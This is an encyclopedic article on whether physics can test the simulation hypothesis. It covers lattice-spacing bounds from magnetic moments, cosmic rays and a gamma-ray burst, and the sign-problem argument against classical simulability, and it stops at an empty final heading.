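# Physical tests of the simulation hypothesis

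## The simulation hypothesis and what a physical test must assume

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we observe is the output of a computer built by others, called the simulators. Similar ideas appear in Zhuangzi's dream of being a butterfly and in Plato's cave, and Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3* gave the hypothesis a recognisably modern form. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses this history in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022). More recently, physicists have taken up the narrower question of whether anything we can measure or calculate bears on the claim. They have looked for traces of a computational grid, asked whether a computer could reproduce our physics, and estimated the resources a simulation would need.

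Most current interest in the simulation hypothesis goes back to an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. He concluded that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it could run detailed simulations of its ancestors; any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many such simulations; or we are almost certainly living in one. If the first two propositions are false, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and nobody can tell from their own experience which group they belong to. If they all guessed that they were unsimulated, nearly all of them would be wrong. The simulation hypothesis is only the third proposition, so one can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives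 the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

### Versions of the hypothesis

Nobody can test the hypothesis in this bare form, because it doesn't specify what kind of computer the simulators use, how much of the world they compute, or what laws of nature they live under. Each of these affects what we should expect to see.

A full simulation computes all the physics everywhere, down to some smallest scale. The simulators might run it on a classical computer, which stores definite bits as our laptops do, or on a quantum computer, which stores and processes information in quantum states. The work needed to simulate some quantum systems on a classical computer seems to grow exponentially with the size of the system. Physicists who argue that our world can't be computed rely on this growth, and the obvious way for the simulators to avoid it is to use a quantum computer.

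A partial simulation computes only enough to look real to the observers inside. The interior of a rock might have no atoms until someone puts a slice of it under an electron microscope. Chalmers makes nearly the same distinction in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, a book excerpt published in Nautilus, between "global" simulations of a whole universe and "local" ones that cover a part of it in detail. He also separates perfect simulations, which follow the laws of physics exactly, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. The two distinctions are independent, so a simulation could cover the whole universe and still only approximate its physics.

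A test must also assume something about the simulators' own laws of physics. If they live under our physics, the limits we know on energy and information bind them too, and one can ask whether they could carry out the computation, as Vazza (2025) does in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. If they live under other physics, that kind of estimate is no longer reliable. Kipping (2020) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* that if we are simulated, everything we know about physics is local to the simulation, and the rules of the parent world may be entirely different. Kipping infers that physical arguments cannot convincingly reject Bostrom's argument.

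That inference is too hasty where the argument rests on mathematics. A proof that a classical computer needs exponentially many steps for some task holds in every universe. But the local physics determines how many steps a computer can carry out, and whether a more powerful kind of computer can be built. In his 2024 blog post *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the extreme case in which our physics is uncomputable, so that no ordinary computer could reproduce it even with unlimited time. Simulators whose own physics was uncomputable in the same way could still simulate us. We would therefore learn something profound about any machine simulating us, but not whether the simulators exist.

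Which physics should we expect them to have? Bostrom's argument is about civilisations that simulate their own evolutionary history, and this suggests simulators who live under laws like ours. Aaronson objects that a simulated universe has to run on a computer that fits inside the simulators' universe, and so must presumably be smaller than theirs. If someone is simulating everything we see through our telescopes, they live somewhere bigger, and they aren't our descendants. (Aaronson grants that a low-resolution simulation, with the distant galaxies barely sketched in, would escape the objection, though he finds such escapes confusing.)

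Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that it is mathematically possible for us to be a simulation that we ourselves are running. The proof assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process we can observe, and applies a classical theorem about programs that can generate and run exact copies of themselves. But the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't resolve Aaronson's worry about a finite universe. Wolpert's later work precisely defines what it means for one universe to simulate another, which few people had attempted, but Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) states clearly that the framework offers no experimental tests.

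Bostrom points out that even if full simulations are feasible, the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so a simulated person is probably in a partial simulation. How much simulators could leave out is disputed. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) argues that a small simulation is hard to keep small once its inhabitants travel and make video calls. Still, if Bostrom is right about computing power, physical tests face a problem, because his count of simulated people mostly supports partial simulations, while searches for a grid work best for detecting full ones.

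### What a lattice is

The search for a grid starts from the way physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons and holds atomic nuclei together. The theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), describes fields that have a value at every point of continuous space and time. A computer cannot store infinitely many values, so physicists replace the continuum with a lattice, a regular grid of points, and track the fields only at the points and along the links between them. The distance between neighbouring points is the lattice spacing, b.

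Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, describe how far such simulations had got by then. One long-running programme had used grid spacings from 0.18 down to 0.045 femtometres (a femtometre, fm, is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, somewhat less than the width of a proton) in boxes 2.5 to 5.8 fm across. Another used a spacing of about 0.1 fm in boxes of 2.4 to 4.9 fm, or roughly 24 to 49 points along each edge. Boxes this size have room for only a few protons. The computation required grows roughly as the fifth power of the box length divided by the sixth power of the spacing, so doubling the box length multiplies it by about 32 and halving the spacing multiplies it by about 64. This gives anyone running such a simulation a strong reason to use the coarsest grid that will do the job, and people who hope to detect a grid are relying on that.

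Physicists usually quote the spacing as an energy. In quantum mechanics a particle's momentum goes up as its wavelength goes down, so a short distance corresponds to a high energy. To convert, divide 0.197 GeV fm (the reduced Planck constant times the speed of light) by the length. A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a little more than the energy locked up in the mass of a proton. For the 0.1 fm lattice:

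1/b = 0.197 GeV fm ÷ 0.1 fm ≈ 2 GeV.

For a lattice ten times finer, 1/b would be about 20 GeV. A lattice can't carry a wave much shorter than its spacing, b, so 1/b is roughly the highest energy a particle on it can have. Particles with far less energy have wavelengths that stretch over many lattice points, and for them the lattice is nearly smooth. Cosmic rays, the most energetic particles we can observe, are therefore the natural place to look for a lattice.

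A grid has preferred directions. On a cubic lattice, the nearest point along an axis is a distance b away, while the nearest point along the diagonal of a face is about 1.4 b away. A particle moving along an axis therefore has a slightly different relation between energy and momentum from one moving diagonally. This breaks Lorentz invariance, the rule of special relativity that physical laws are the same in every direction and at every constant velocity. Physicists call such departures lattice artefacts because only the grid causes them, and treat them as errors to remove from their own calculations. With the simplest methods, the largest artefacts shrink in proportion to b. Adding a correction term to the equations cancels these and leaves a remainder that shrinks as b². For a particle at a thousandth of the energy 1/b, this reduces the error very roughly from one part in a thousand to one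 part in a million.

### How a test works

A test of the simulation hypothesis begins with an assumption about how the simulators work. Physicists use that assumption to derive a trace that observers inside the simulation would see and would not otherwise expect, and then they look for it.

Beane and colleagues are unusually open about their assumptions. They assume a classical computer, a cubic lattice and an unimproved method, meaning one without the correction terms, because they expect early simulators to start with the technique that needs the least computation, as early lattice physicists did. They set aside how much information the machine would have to store and move. From these assumptions they derive, among other things, that the highest-energy cosmic rays should arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Failing to find this pattern would rule out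 only the full set of assumptions taken together, and only for lattice spacings coarse enough to produce a visible effect. Simulators could still have used a finer grid or a better method. The three physicists acknowledge that all but the very earliest universe simulations would probably use an improved method. The assumption of a cubic lattice may matter less, because they expect cosmic rays to show the symmetry of a non-cubic lattice at some level too.

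Finding a trace wouldn't establish that we live in a simulation either. A field that fills space and points in one direction would also make physics depend on direction, without any computer. A cubic pattern would be far more suggestive, but physicists have considered the possibility that space itself consists of nodes and links at some tiny scale, and a grid of that kind wouldn't require a simulator.

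Other assumptions about method lead to other traces. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) collect several in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of proposed signs of advanced technology. If the simulators' machine rounds its numbers, the constants of nature might drift, or conservation laws might fail briefly in one place. If it avoids hard computations, physical states too complex to simulate might never occur. They also mention the suggestion that quantum indeterminacy, the lack of a definite state before measurement, saves computation on things nobody is observing. As it stands, that suggestion gives no way to detect a simulation, because ordinary quantum mechanics also predicts indeterminacy in a world without simulators.

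A failed search should barely change the probability that we are simulated if few simulations would leave a trace we could see. As an illustration, suppose the odds that we are simulated start out even and 1% of simulations would leave such a trace. Of 2,000 equally likely worlds, 1,000 are then simulated, and ten of those show the trace. If we look and find nothing, we can't be in one of those ten. That leaves 990 simulated worlds out of 1,990, so the probability that we are simulated falls from 50% to about 49.7%.

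If p is the starting probability that we are in a simulation and f is the fraction of simulations that would leave a visible trace, a failed search leaves a probability of p(1 − f)/(1 − pf). The size of the drop depends heavily on f. A failed search lowers a 50% probability to 33% if half of all simulations would show the trace, and to 9% if nine in ten would. But nobody has a sample of simulations from which to measure f, and people who disagree about a null result are often disagreeing about this number. A successful search could change the probability much more. Suppose we start at 50%, and ten in a thousand simulated worlds show the trace, while one in a thousand unsimulated worlds shows it for natural reasons. Finding the trace then raises the probability to 91%. If ten in a thousand unsimulated worlds also show it, the probability stays at 50%.

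The even odds have some support. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it the same starting weight as the hypothesis that somebody does. If somebody does, and N simulated realities exist alongside one real one, the chance of being in a simulation is N/(N + 1). The starting weight halves that chance, so the overall figure approaches but never reaches 50% as N grows. This result depends on the merging. Someone who gave Bostrom's three propositions equal weight would start at 33.3%, and the failed search above would lower that to 33.1%.

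### Bostrom on testability

Bostrom holds that the hypothesis is testable in this probabilistic sense. The simulators could all but settle it by making a window pop up in front of you with a message explaining the situation, or by lifting you out into their own world. Other evidence would work indirectly, through the three propositions. If we learned that some hazard destroys practically every civilisation before it reaches technological maturity, the first proposition would become more probable and the simulation hypothesis less so. If our own civilisation came close to maturity with no such danger in sight, the simulation hypothesis would become more probable. This evidence concerns the prospects of civilisations, so it would bear on partial simulations as much as full ones, unlike the results of a search for a lattice.

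Bostrom doubts that a simple experiment could settle the question. He sees little reason for superintelligent simulators to use the crude lattice that Beane and colleagues' test could detect, and he thinks a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power. Simulators who wanted to stay hidden could also fake the result by altering the instrument readings, the data files or the experimenters' memories. Chalmers similarly argues in the interview with Nautilus that no evidence could ever prove we are not in a perfect simulation, because a perfect simulation would contain the same evidence. He allows that we might detect a glitchy, approximate simulation if its laws of physics held only approximately.

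## Looking for a lattice in cosmic rays and precision measurements

A simulation could be approximate in many ways, and Beane and colleagues worked out one of them in detail. They took the computation that two research programmes had used for lattice simulations of the strong force since 1999 and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. They then extended the line until the simulated boxes reached a micrometre across, about the size of a cell, and a metre, about the size of a person. At a fixed lattice spacing, widening a box from 5 femtometres to a micrometre multiplies the computation by about 3 × 10⁴¹, and widening it to a metre multiplies it by about 3 × 10⁷¹. If computing power doubled every year, it would grow by the first factor in about 140 years and by the second in about 240.

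The three physicists point out that the growth might stop, and that human extinction would certainly stop it. Even if it continues, we can't infer that anyone has already simulated us. The trend only makes it less arbitrary to assume that simulators would begin with the same methods as lattice physicists did.

### Magnetism on a lattice

Electrons, muons and quarks are all fermions. Putting a fermion on a lattice in the most obvious way produces unwanted extra copies of it. The physicist Kenneth Wilson found the simplest fix, which is to add a term to the equations that makes the copies too heavy to affect the results. This term also introduces an error proportional to the lattice spacing b, which for a charged particle acts like a little extra magnetism.

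This makes the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, a useful probe. It behaves like a tiny spinning magnet whose strength physicists express as a number, g. Without quantum corrections, g/2 would be exactly 1. The corrections raise it to about 1.00117, and an unimproved Wilson lattice would raise it further, by roughly the muon's mass times b.

In 2012 the measured value of g/2 exceeded the theoretical one by 2.87 × 10⁻⁹, or about 3.6 standard deviations. The theoretical value relied on the strength of electromagnetism, which physicists had worked out from the electron's g. A lattice would have distorted that number too, so one has to subtract the electron's mass from the muon's:

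b = 2.87 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.1057 − 0.0005) GeV ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ GeV⁻¹.

If the lattice caused the whole discrepancy, 1/b was therefore about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV.

The discrepancy has since mostly disappeared because the theoretical value changed, while the measured value barely moved. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, reported the final result from Fermilab, where they stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how much faster their spins turned than the muons circled the ring. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, give measured and theoretical values that differ by only 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a combined uncertainty of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding one standard deviation to this difference and repeating the calculation gives 1/b above about 1 × 10⁸ GeV.

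Theorists closed the gap largely with better lattice calculations of the strong force. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) combines a lattice calculation with collider data and comes within half a standard deviation of the measurement, which would raise the limit to roughly 2 × 10⁸ GeV. The older method uses collider data alone and still gives widely different values depending on the experiment, so the theoretical value may not be settled.

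The electron gives a tighter limit. Physicists can calculate the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, either from the electron's g or from the recoil of an atom that absorbs light. A lattice would shift the value calculated from g but hardly affect the one from recoil. In 2012 the two values agreed within their errors, and Beane and colleagues concluded that 1/b was at least 4 × 10⁸ GeV. Hertzog and Hoferichter now put the largest unexplained contribution to the electron's g/2 at about 1.0 × 10⁻¹². Dividing the electron's mass by this gives a limit of 5 × 10⁸ GeV. This barely improves on the 2012 limit because determinations of the fine-structure constant disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. Resolving that disagreement would bring the limit to about 3 × 10⁹ GeV, and better measurements could raise it another tenfold.

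An undiscovered particle could also shift g, so a discrepancy would not identify a grid. Dependence on direction would be more distinctive. In an atom, it would split energy levels that would otherwise be equal, but the splitting shrinks as b² and is only about 10⁻²⁶ eV for 1/b = 10⁸ GeV. Light of that energy would take thousands of years to complete one oscillation, so atomic spectra cannot reveal the splitting.

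### The highest energy a lattice allows

Directional effects become large only when a particle's energy approaches 1/b. For a massless boson, such as a photon, Beane and colleagues give this relation between energy E and momentum k:

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2).

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of the momentum along the three lattice axes, in units where the speed of light is 1. When b is tiny, the relation reduces to E = k. Each squared sine is at most 1, which limits the particle's energy. For a particle moving along an axis, two of the components are zero, so the right-hand side is at most 1 and the energy is at most (2/b) arcsinh 1, or about 1.76/b. For a particle moving along the body diagonal of the lattice cubes, all three components are equal, so the right-hand side can reach 3 and the maximum energy is (2/b) arcsinh √3, or about 2.63/b. For protons,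 which are fermions, the corresponding Wilson equation gives maxima of about 1.10/b and 1.95/b in these two directions.

Either way, the most energetic particles could travel only near the diagonals. A cube has four body diagonals with two ends each, so the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive from patches of sky around eight points, arranged like the corners of a cube. In a University of Washington news release, Savage called this "the first testable signature of such an idea".

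The GZK cut-off complicates the search. Above a certain energy, protons collide with photons of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and lose energy by producing other particles, so few such protons reach us from far away. If 1/b is well above the cut-off, these collisions limit the protons' energy before the lattice does, and the eight patches do not appear. A weaker effect remains because the photon energy needed to start the losses depends slightly on direction. The paper's formula gives a difference of about 0.28 (bk)² between an axis and a diagonal. For a proton of 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, the difference is 7% if 1/b is 10¹¹ GeV and 0.07% if 1/b is 10¹² GeV.

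Beane and colleagues reason that the lattice must allow energies at least up to the cut-off, since cosmic rays reach it, which gives 1/b of at least about 10¹¹ GeV. But they put the cut-off at 6 × 10²⁰ eV, and the correct figure is the usual one, near 5 × 10¹⁹ eV. A proton of that energy can already produce a pion, the lightest particle made of quarks, in a head-on collision with a background photon of about twice the average energy. The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2024), in *Large-scale cosmic ray anisotropies with 19 years of data*, likewise estimates that the distance from which cosmic rays can reach us shrinks about tenfold between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ eV. Setting 1/b equal to the corrected cut-off gives 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, half the published bound. Using the maxima of 1.76/b and 2.63/b instead gives 2 to 3 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

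Single events can restore some support for the published figure. In 2021 the Telescope Array, a cosmic-ray observatory in Utah, recorded a particle of about 2.4 × 10²⁰ eV. A lattice needs 1/b of about 10¹¹ GeV to allow a particle with that much energy, even one travelling along a diagonal.

A larger uncertainty is whether these equations apply to cosmic rays at all. Beane and colleagues assume that protons obey them, although a proton is a composite of quarks and gluons. The equations can't apply to every composite object. A hard-thrown cricket ball carries more energy than any known cosmic ray, and a lattice wouldn't stop it, because its atoms share the energy. Many cosmic rays are also composites of this kind. In the model that best fits Auger's data, the high-energy sources emit mostly nitrogen and helium nuclei. If the 14 protons and neutrons in a nitrogen nucleus share its energy equally,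 the bound drops by a factor of 14, to below 10¹⁰ GeV.

### The cosmic-ray sky

Physicists describe variations in brightness across the sky as a sum of patterns of increasing order. Order 1, the dipole, is brighter on one side of the sky than on the other, and order 2 is the quadrupole. The symmetry of a cube excludes orders 1, 2 and 3, so a cubic pattern would first appear at order 4, the hexadecapole, and then at orders 6 and 8.

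The Pierre Auger Collaboration measured orders 1 to 20 in four energy bands at its observatory in Argentina. It found a clear dipole of 7.4% above 8 × 10¹⁸ eV and no other significant pattern, including at order 4. Order 17 in the lowest band and order 8 between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10¹⁹ eV stood out at first, though only order 8 is compatible with a cube. After the collaboration allowed for the 80 combinations of order and band it had tried, the probability of such a result by chance was 3.3% for order 17 and 26.5% for order 8.

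This search is weakest at the energies that matter most, because only 2,738 of the events exceeded 3.2 × 10¹⁹ eV. With that many events, chance fluctuations are about 2% even in an ideal analysis, so a cubic pattern of a few per cent could easily have escaped notice.

Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions*, searched the same 19 years of data for the strongest single excess of any width. Above 3.2 × 10¹⁹ eV, they found a dipole of about 14% and indications of a second excess, roughly 16° wide, near the galaxy Centaurus A. A dipole doesn't have the symmetry of a cubic lattice, and a lattice that produced an excess toward one corner of a cube should also produce excesses toward the other seven.

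Auger covers only 85% of the sky, which makes it hard to separate the components of a complicated pattern. *New full-sky studies* (Urban 2025) describes a joint analysis with the Telescope Array that covers the whole sky and measures every order up to 20 independently. A direct search for a cubic pattern would need full-sky coverage like this.

Even a significant hexadecapole wouldn't be enough to show a lattice, because ordinary astrophysics also makes the sky uneven. The sources follow the uneven distribution of nearby galaxies, and our Galaxy's magnetic field can turn a pure dipole into a pattern with higher orders. Wittkowski and Kampert (2017), in *On the anisotropy in the arrival directions of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays*, simulated cosmic rays travelling from realistic sources and obtained a pronounced dipole with weak higher orders, similar to Auger's measurements. A lattice would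 have to produce a more specific pattern, with the proportions of a cube, the same axes at every energy and, well below 1/b, a strength that grows as the square of the energy.

Magnetic fields would probably blur that weaker pattern, since protons lose energy while travelling in directions different from the ones they arrive in. The fields shouldn't erase the eight patches, because the maximum energy for each direction applies at Earth as well as at the source. A particle above the limit for an axis can't arrive along that axis, however much its path has bent.

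### A tighter limit from a gamma-ray burst

Photons avoid the problem of composite particles. On the lattice that Beane and colleagues assume, higher-energy photons travel more slowly than lower-energy ones. For energies far below 1/b, the boson equation above gives a speed of 1 − (bE)²/4 along an axis and 1 − (bE)²/6 along a body diagonal, as a fraction of the normal speed of light. The difference in speed is tiny, but the resulting delay grows with the distance travelled.

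In October 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever observed, with photons of up to about 13,000 GeV. *Constraints on Lorentz invariance violation from the LHAASO observation of GRB 221009A* (Yang, Bi and Yin, 2023) finds that the burst's rapid rise and slow decay constrain slower-than-light photons, the kind a lattice would produce, especially well. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (LHAASO Collaboration, 2024) sets a lower limit of 6 × 10⁻⁸ Planck energies, or about 7 × 10¹¹ GeV, on the energy scale of any slowing that grows as the square of the photon energy.

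In the usual convention for such limits, this corresponds to 1/b above 2.4 × 10¹¹ GeV if the photons travelled along a diagonal and 3.0 × 10¹¹ GeV if along an axis. At that limit, a photon of 10,000 GeV would have fallen behind by less than half a minute after about two billion years. The burst therefore sets a tighter bound than the cosmic rays do, modestly tighter if the cosmic rays are protons and much tighter if they are nuclei.

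Some other tests of Lorentz invariance set much stricter limits, but those limits don't apply to a lattice. They restrict differences between the top speeds of different particles to about one part in 10²¹ or 10²², assuming that each kind of particle has a fixed top speed, whereas on a lattice the speed depends on momentum. One test relies on the fact that a proton moving faster than light would radiate energy even in empty space. Beane and colleagues checked this process numerically with their lattice equations and found that it can't happen at any proton momentum. Another test looks for photons that decay into an electron and a positron, which on the lattice becomes possible only at energies close to 1/b.

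### What a better method would hide

Most of these limits depend on the simulators using the unimproved method, which human physicists have largely moved on from. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, used improved Wilson fermions at six lattice spacings. Stokes and colleagues used an improved treatment of the force field at seven spacings. Both teams extrapolated their results to zero spacing. Simulators could also use the improved equations, though they couldn't hide a grid from us by extrapolating, because we would live in a single run at a single spacing.

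The table roughly shows the consequences. Its last column assumes that improvement removes the largest error completely and that the next one has a coefficient of about 1. The error then shrinks as b² instead of b for the muon and electron, and as b⁴ instead of b² for the photon.

| Measurement | Limit on 1/b, unimproved | Limit on 1/b, improved |
|---|---|---|
| Muon g | 10⁸ GeV | 3,000 GeV |
| Electron g | 5 × 10⁸ GeV | 500 GeV |
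| Gamma-ray burst | 2.4–3.0 × 10¹¹ GeV | about 10⁸ GeV |
| Highest-energy cosmic ray, if a proton | about 10¹¹ GeV | about 10¹¹ GeV |

The magnetic limits become much weaker if the equations are improved. They also disappear under methods that preserve chiral symmetry, the independence of left-handed and right-handed massless particles. Wilson's extra term breaks this symmetry. Beane and colleagues call the magnetic limits estimates because they left out the weak force, for which nobody had a working lattice method. The cosmic-ray limit survives because every lattice has a shortest wavelength, however good the equations are, but it depends on the composition of the cosmic rays. Improved equations for light could weaken the limit from the burst.

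Bostrom objects that a uniform grid would be wasteful. He expects superintelligent simulators to do without one and generate plausible sensory impressions from a crude model of each person's surroundings. Beane and colleagues partly agree. They expect our own descendants to use meshes that adapt to the scale of the problem, and fluid equations where those are enough. Such a simulation would not need a fine grid for the space between galaxies, and a cosmic ray might exist only as a reading in a detector. Bostrom's objection is convincing for partial simulations. For anyone who thinks most simulations are partial, the failure to find a lattice is therefore hardly evidence against the simulation hypothesis.

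Bostrom would also prefer that nobody ran a decisive test. He cites the philosopher Preston Greene's argument that if simulators are studying how unsimulated civilisations develop, they might shut down a simulation once its inhabitants discovered they were in one. He doesn't think the danger is pressing, because he expects such a test to be very hard to design.

### A lattice without simulators

If physicists found a cubic pattern, it could come from a natural lattice rather than a simulation. Konrad Zuse proposed in 1969 that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by fixed rules, and Edward Fredkin, Stephen Wolfram and Gerard 't Hooft later explored related ideas. Most particle physicists have shown little interest. A grid in space generally gives different particles different top speeds, and matching the strict experimental limits on those differences would require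 fine-tuning many quantities.

Beane and colleagues argue that a simulation avoids this problem in the same way as a lattice calculation. Such calculations replace ordinary time with a mathematically imaginary version that behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the symmetry of the four-dimensional grid keeps the top speeds equal. It isn't clear that simulators could do this, because calculations in imaginary time produce statistical averages, not a history that anyone could live through. If the symmetry did protect a simulated world, it could presumably protect a natural lattice too.

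The spacing would be a better clue to the grid's origin. Physicists who consider natural grids usually expect a spacing near the Planck length, which corresponds to an energy of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV and is about 40 million times finer than the finest spacing the gamma-ray burst can rule out. A grid just beyond the present limits would be far coarser than most theories of natural discreteness suggest, but simulators trying to save computation would have an obvious reason to choose it.

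## Arguments that our physics cannot be computed

Researchers who search for a lattice assume that a computer could run physics like ours. Some physicists have argued that this is impossible, at least for certain kinds of computer. If a classical computer can't reproduce something we observe, we aren't living in a full simulation on one, however fine the grid.

The best-known argument comes from news coverage of a technical paper. In *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) proved that a standard form of quantum Monte Carlo, a popular method for simulating quantum systems, must fail for certain states of matter. News outlets reported this as proof that we are not living in a simulation, but Ringel and Kovrizhin never mention the simulation hypothesis.

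### Quantum Monte Carlo and the sign problem

A quantum system can be in a combination of all its possible configurations, and a computer that tracks the whole combination must store a number for each configuration. Thirty particles with two states each have about a billion configurations, and 300 such particles have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Quantum Monte Carlo avoids storing all these numbers by estimating averages from a random sample.

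Physicists rewrite the quantum system as a classical one with an extra dimension so that they can sample it. The properties of a system at a given temperature follow from a sum called the partition function, which has the same form as evolution through a stretch of imaginary time. Physicists cut this stretch into thin slices and give the system a definite configuration in each slice, so a row of quantum spins becomes a two-dimensional sheet of classical ones. Each step from one slice to the next has a weight, given by a table of numbers called the transfer operator. A history is a sequence of configurations that ends where it began, and its weight is the product of the weights of its steps. The partition function is the sum of the weights of all histories. If every weight is positive, the weights act as probabilities, and a computer can sample the most likely histories and ignore the rest.

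Problems arise when some weights are negative. For example, quantum mechanics allows a single particle on a triangle of three sites to have, in each step, a weight of 1 for staying put and −½ for hopping to either of the other sites. With three slices there are 27 histories.

| What the particle does | Number of histories | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hops to another site and back | 18 | ¼ | 4.5 |
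| Goes all the way round | 6 | −⅛ | −0.75 |

The partition function is 6.75, but some of the weights in it are negative, and no computer can choose a history with a negative probability. The usual workaround is to ignore the minus signs while sampling and restore them when averaging. Without the minus signs, the weights add up to 8.25, so the average sign is 6.75 ÷ 8.25, or 0.82. About 50 samples are enough to measure this average to within 10%.

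With 30 slices, the average sign drops to 0.00036, and the same precision takes about 800 million samples. With 60 slices, it takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶. This difficulty is called the sign problem, and it arises because the positive and negative histories cancel almost perfectly, leaving the answer as a tiny remainder. In systems of many particles, the computing time typically also grows exponentially with the number of particles.

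Sometimes the signs come only from how we describe the system. We could describe the particle on the triangle by its momentum instead of its position. It has three possible momenta, hopping doesn't change them, and their weights per slice are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Over three slices these give 0 + 3.375 + 3.375 = 6.75, as before, with no negative numbers. Every quantum system has a description like this, but the work needed to find it generally grows exponentially with the system's size. Ringel and Kovrizhin therefore consider only local transformations, in which each new variable depends on a few old ones nearby. In their sense, a system has a sign problem if no local transformation removes the signs.

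### Ringel and Kovrizhin's proof

Their main example is the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in thin layers of particles at very low temperatures, usually in a strong magnetic field. The interior of such a layer is gapped, meaning that disturbing it takes a certain minimum energy. Disturbances with less energy can travel only along the edges, and in many of these systems they travel in only one direction. These disturbances carry heat, so a temperature difference across the layer drives a sideways flow of heat, called the thermal Hall effect.

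Physicists also call this a gravitational response, because twisting the system's geometry has a related effect, giving each edge's contribution to the partition function a complex phase. Ringel and Kovrizhin's main idea was that one can twist a lattice simply by reconnecting its points, which introduces no negative or complex weights. If the weights were all positive before the twist, they should still be positive after it, leaving no source for the phase. Electrical responses don't create the same conflict, because the magnetic flux that produces them can itself introduce complex numbers. Some systems with a quantised electrical Hall response do have sign-free forms.

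The simplest version of the proof starts by assuming that a fractional quantum Hall system on a cylinder, with an edge at each end, does have a local sign-free form.

1. The transfer operator then contains only real, non-negative numbers. The same is true of the translation operator, which shifts everything one lattice step round the cylinder, because a shift only turns one configuration into another.
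2. Because both operators are real, taking the complex conjugate of a state with momentum k gives a state with the same energy and momentum −k.
3. The lowest-energy state is unique on a cylinder. A theorem about non-negative matrices implies that its description is real and non-negative, and that its momentum is zero.
4. An excitation is on the left edge if the right half of the cylinder looks just as it does in the lowest-energy state. Since that state is real, complex conjugation leaves its right half unchanged. The conjugate excitation is therefore on the left edge too.
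5. The left edge must then have excitations running both ways round the cylinder. But the edges of these systems have excitations that run only one way, so the sign-free form cannot exist.

The fourth step depends on the transformation being local. A transformation that mixed variables from opposite ends of the cylinder could put the conjugate excitation on the right edge, where excitations run the other way, and there would be no contradiction.

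The proof needs only a gapped interior and one-way edges, so it applies to every bosonic fractional quantum Hall system with these features. Ringel and Kovrizhin chose bosons to show that the problem doesn't come from the minus sign that fermions produce when two of them swap places. With extra assumptions, they extend the argument to some magnets that develop one-way edges without an external magnetic field. Their proof doesn't cover nonlocal versions of quantum Monte Carlo or other families of algorithms. They note that researchers have also struggled to simulate fractional quantum Hall states with tensor networks, which have no sign problem, but a better algorithm could succeed.

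Later papers call a sign problem "intrinsic" if no local transformation can cure it in any model of a given phase of matter. *Intrinsic sign problem in fermionic and bosonic chiral topological matter* (2020) extends the result to fermions and gives a criterion based on a number c, which measures the one-way heat flow at the edge, and a number h for each kind of particle-like excitation in the interior. A sign-free form requires c/24 to equal one of the values of h, up to a whole number. In the simplest bosonic quantum Hall state, c is 1 and h is 0 or ¼. Neither value of h equals 1/24 up to a whole number, so the sign problem is intrinsic.

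*Most two-dimensional bosonic topological orders forbid sign-problem-free quantum Monte Carlo* (2025) finds the same obstacle in many more phases. However, *Twisted quantum doubles are sign problem-free* (2025) concludes that the family of phases that includes the double semion does not have a sign problem. Matthew Hastings had proved that certain models of the double semion phase have one, and Ringel and Kovrizhin thought it likely that the whole phase does. Ringel and Kovrizhin's theorem still holds, because the phases in this family have no thermal Hall effect.

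### How the result became a headline

The University of Oxford announced the paper in a press release, *Gravitational twists help theoretical physicists shed light on quantum complexity* (2017). The release opened with the question of whether we live in a computer simulation and said that the two physicists had found proof that simulating a certain quantum phenomenon "is impossible as a matter of principle". Further down, it said that the result concerned local quantum Monte Carlo. It ended by suggesting that the work might reassure people who worry about being part of an alien experiment. One headline that followed was "Researchers claim to have found proof we are NOT living in a simulation".

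According to the release, storing information about a few hundred electrons would take a memory with more atoms than the universe contains. This is roughly right for a complete quantum state, since 300 particles have 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations. But physicists knew this long before 2017, and it isn't what Ringel and Kovrizhin proved. Their result concerns quantum Monte Carlo, a method that never stores the complete state.

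### Aaronson's four gaps

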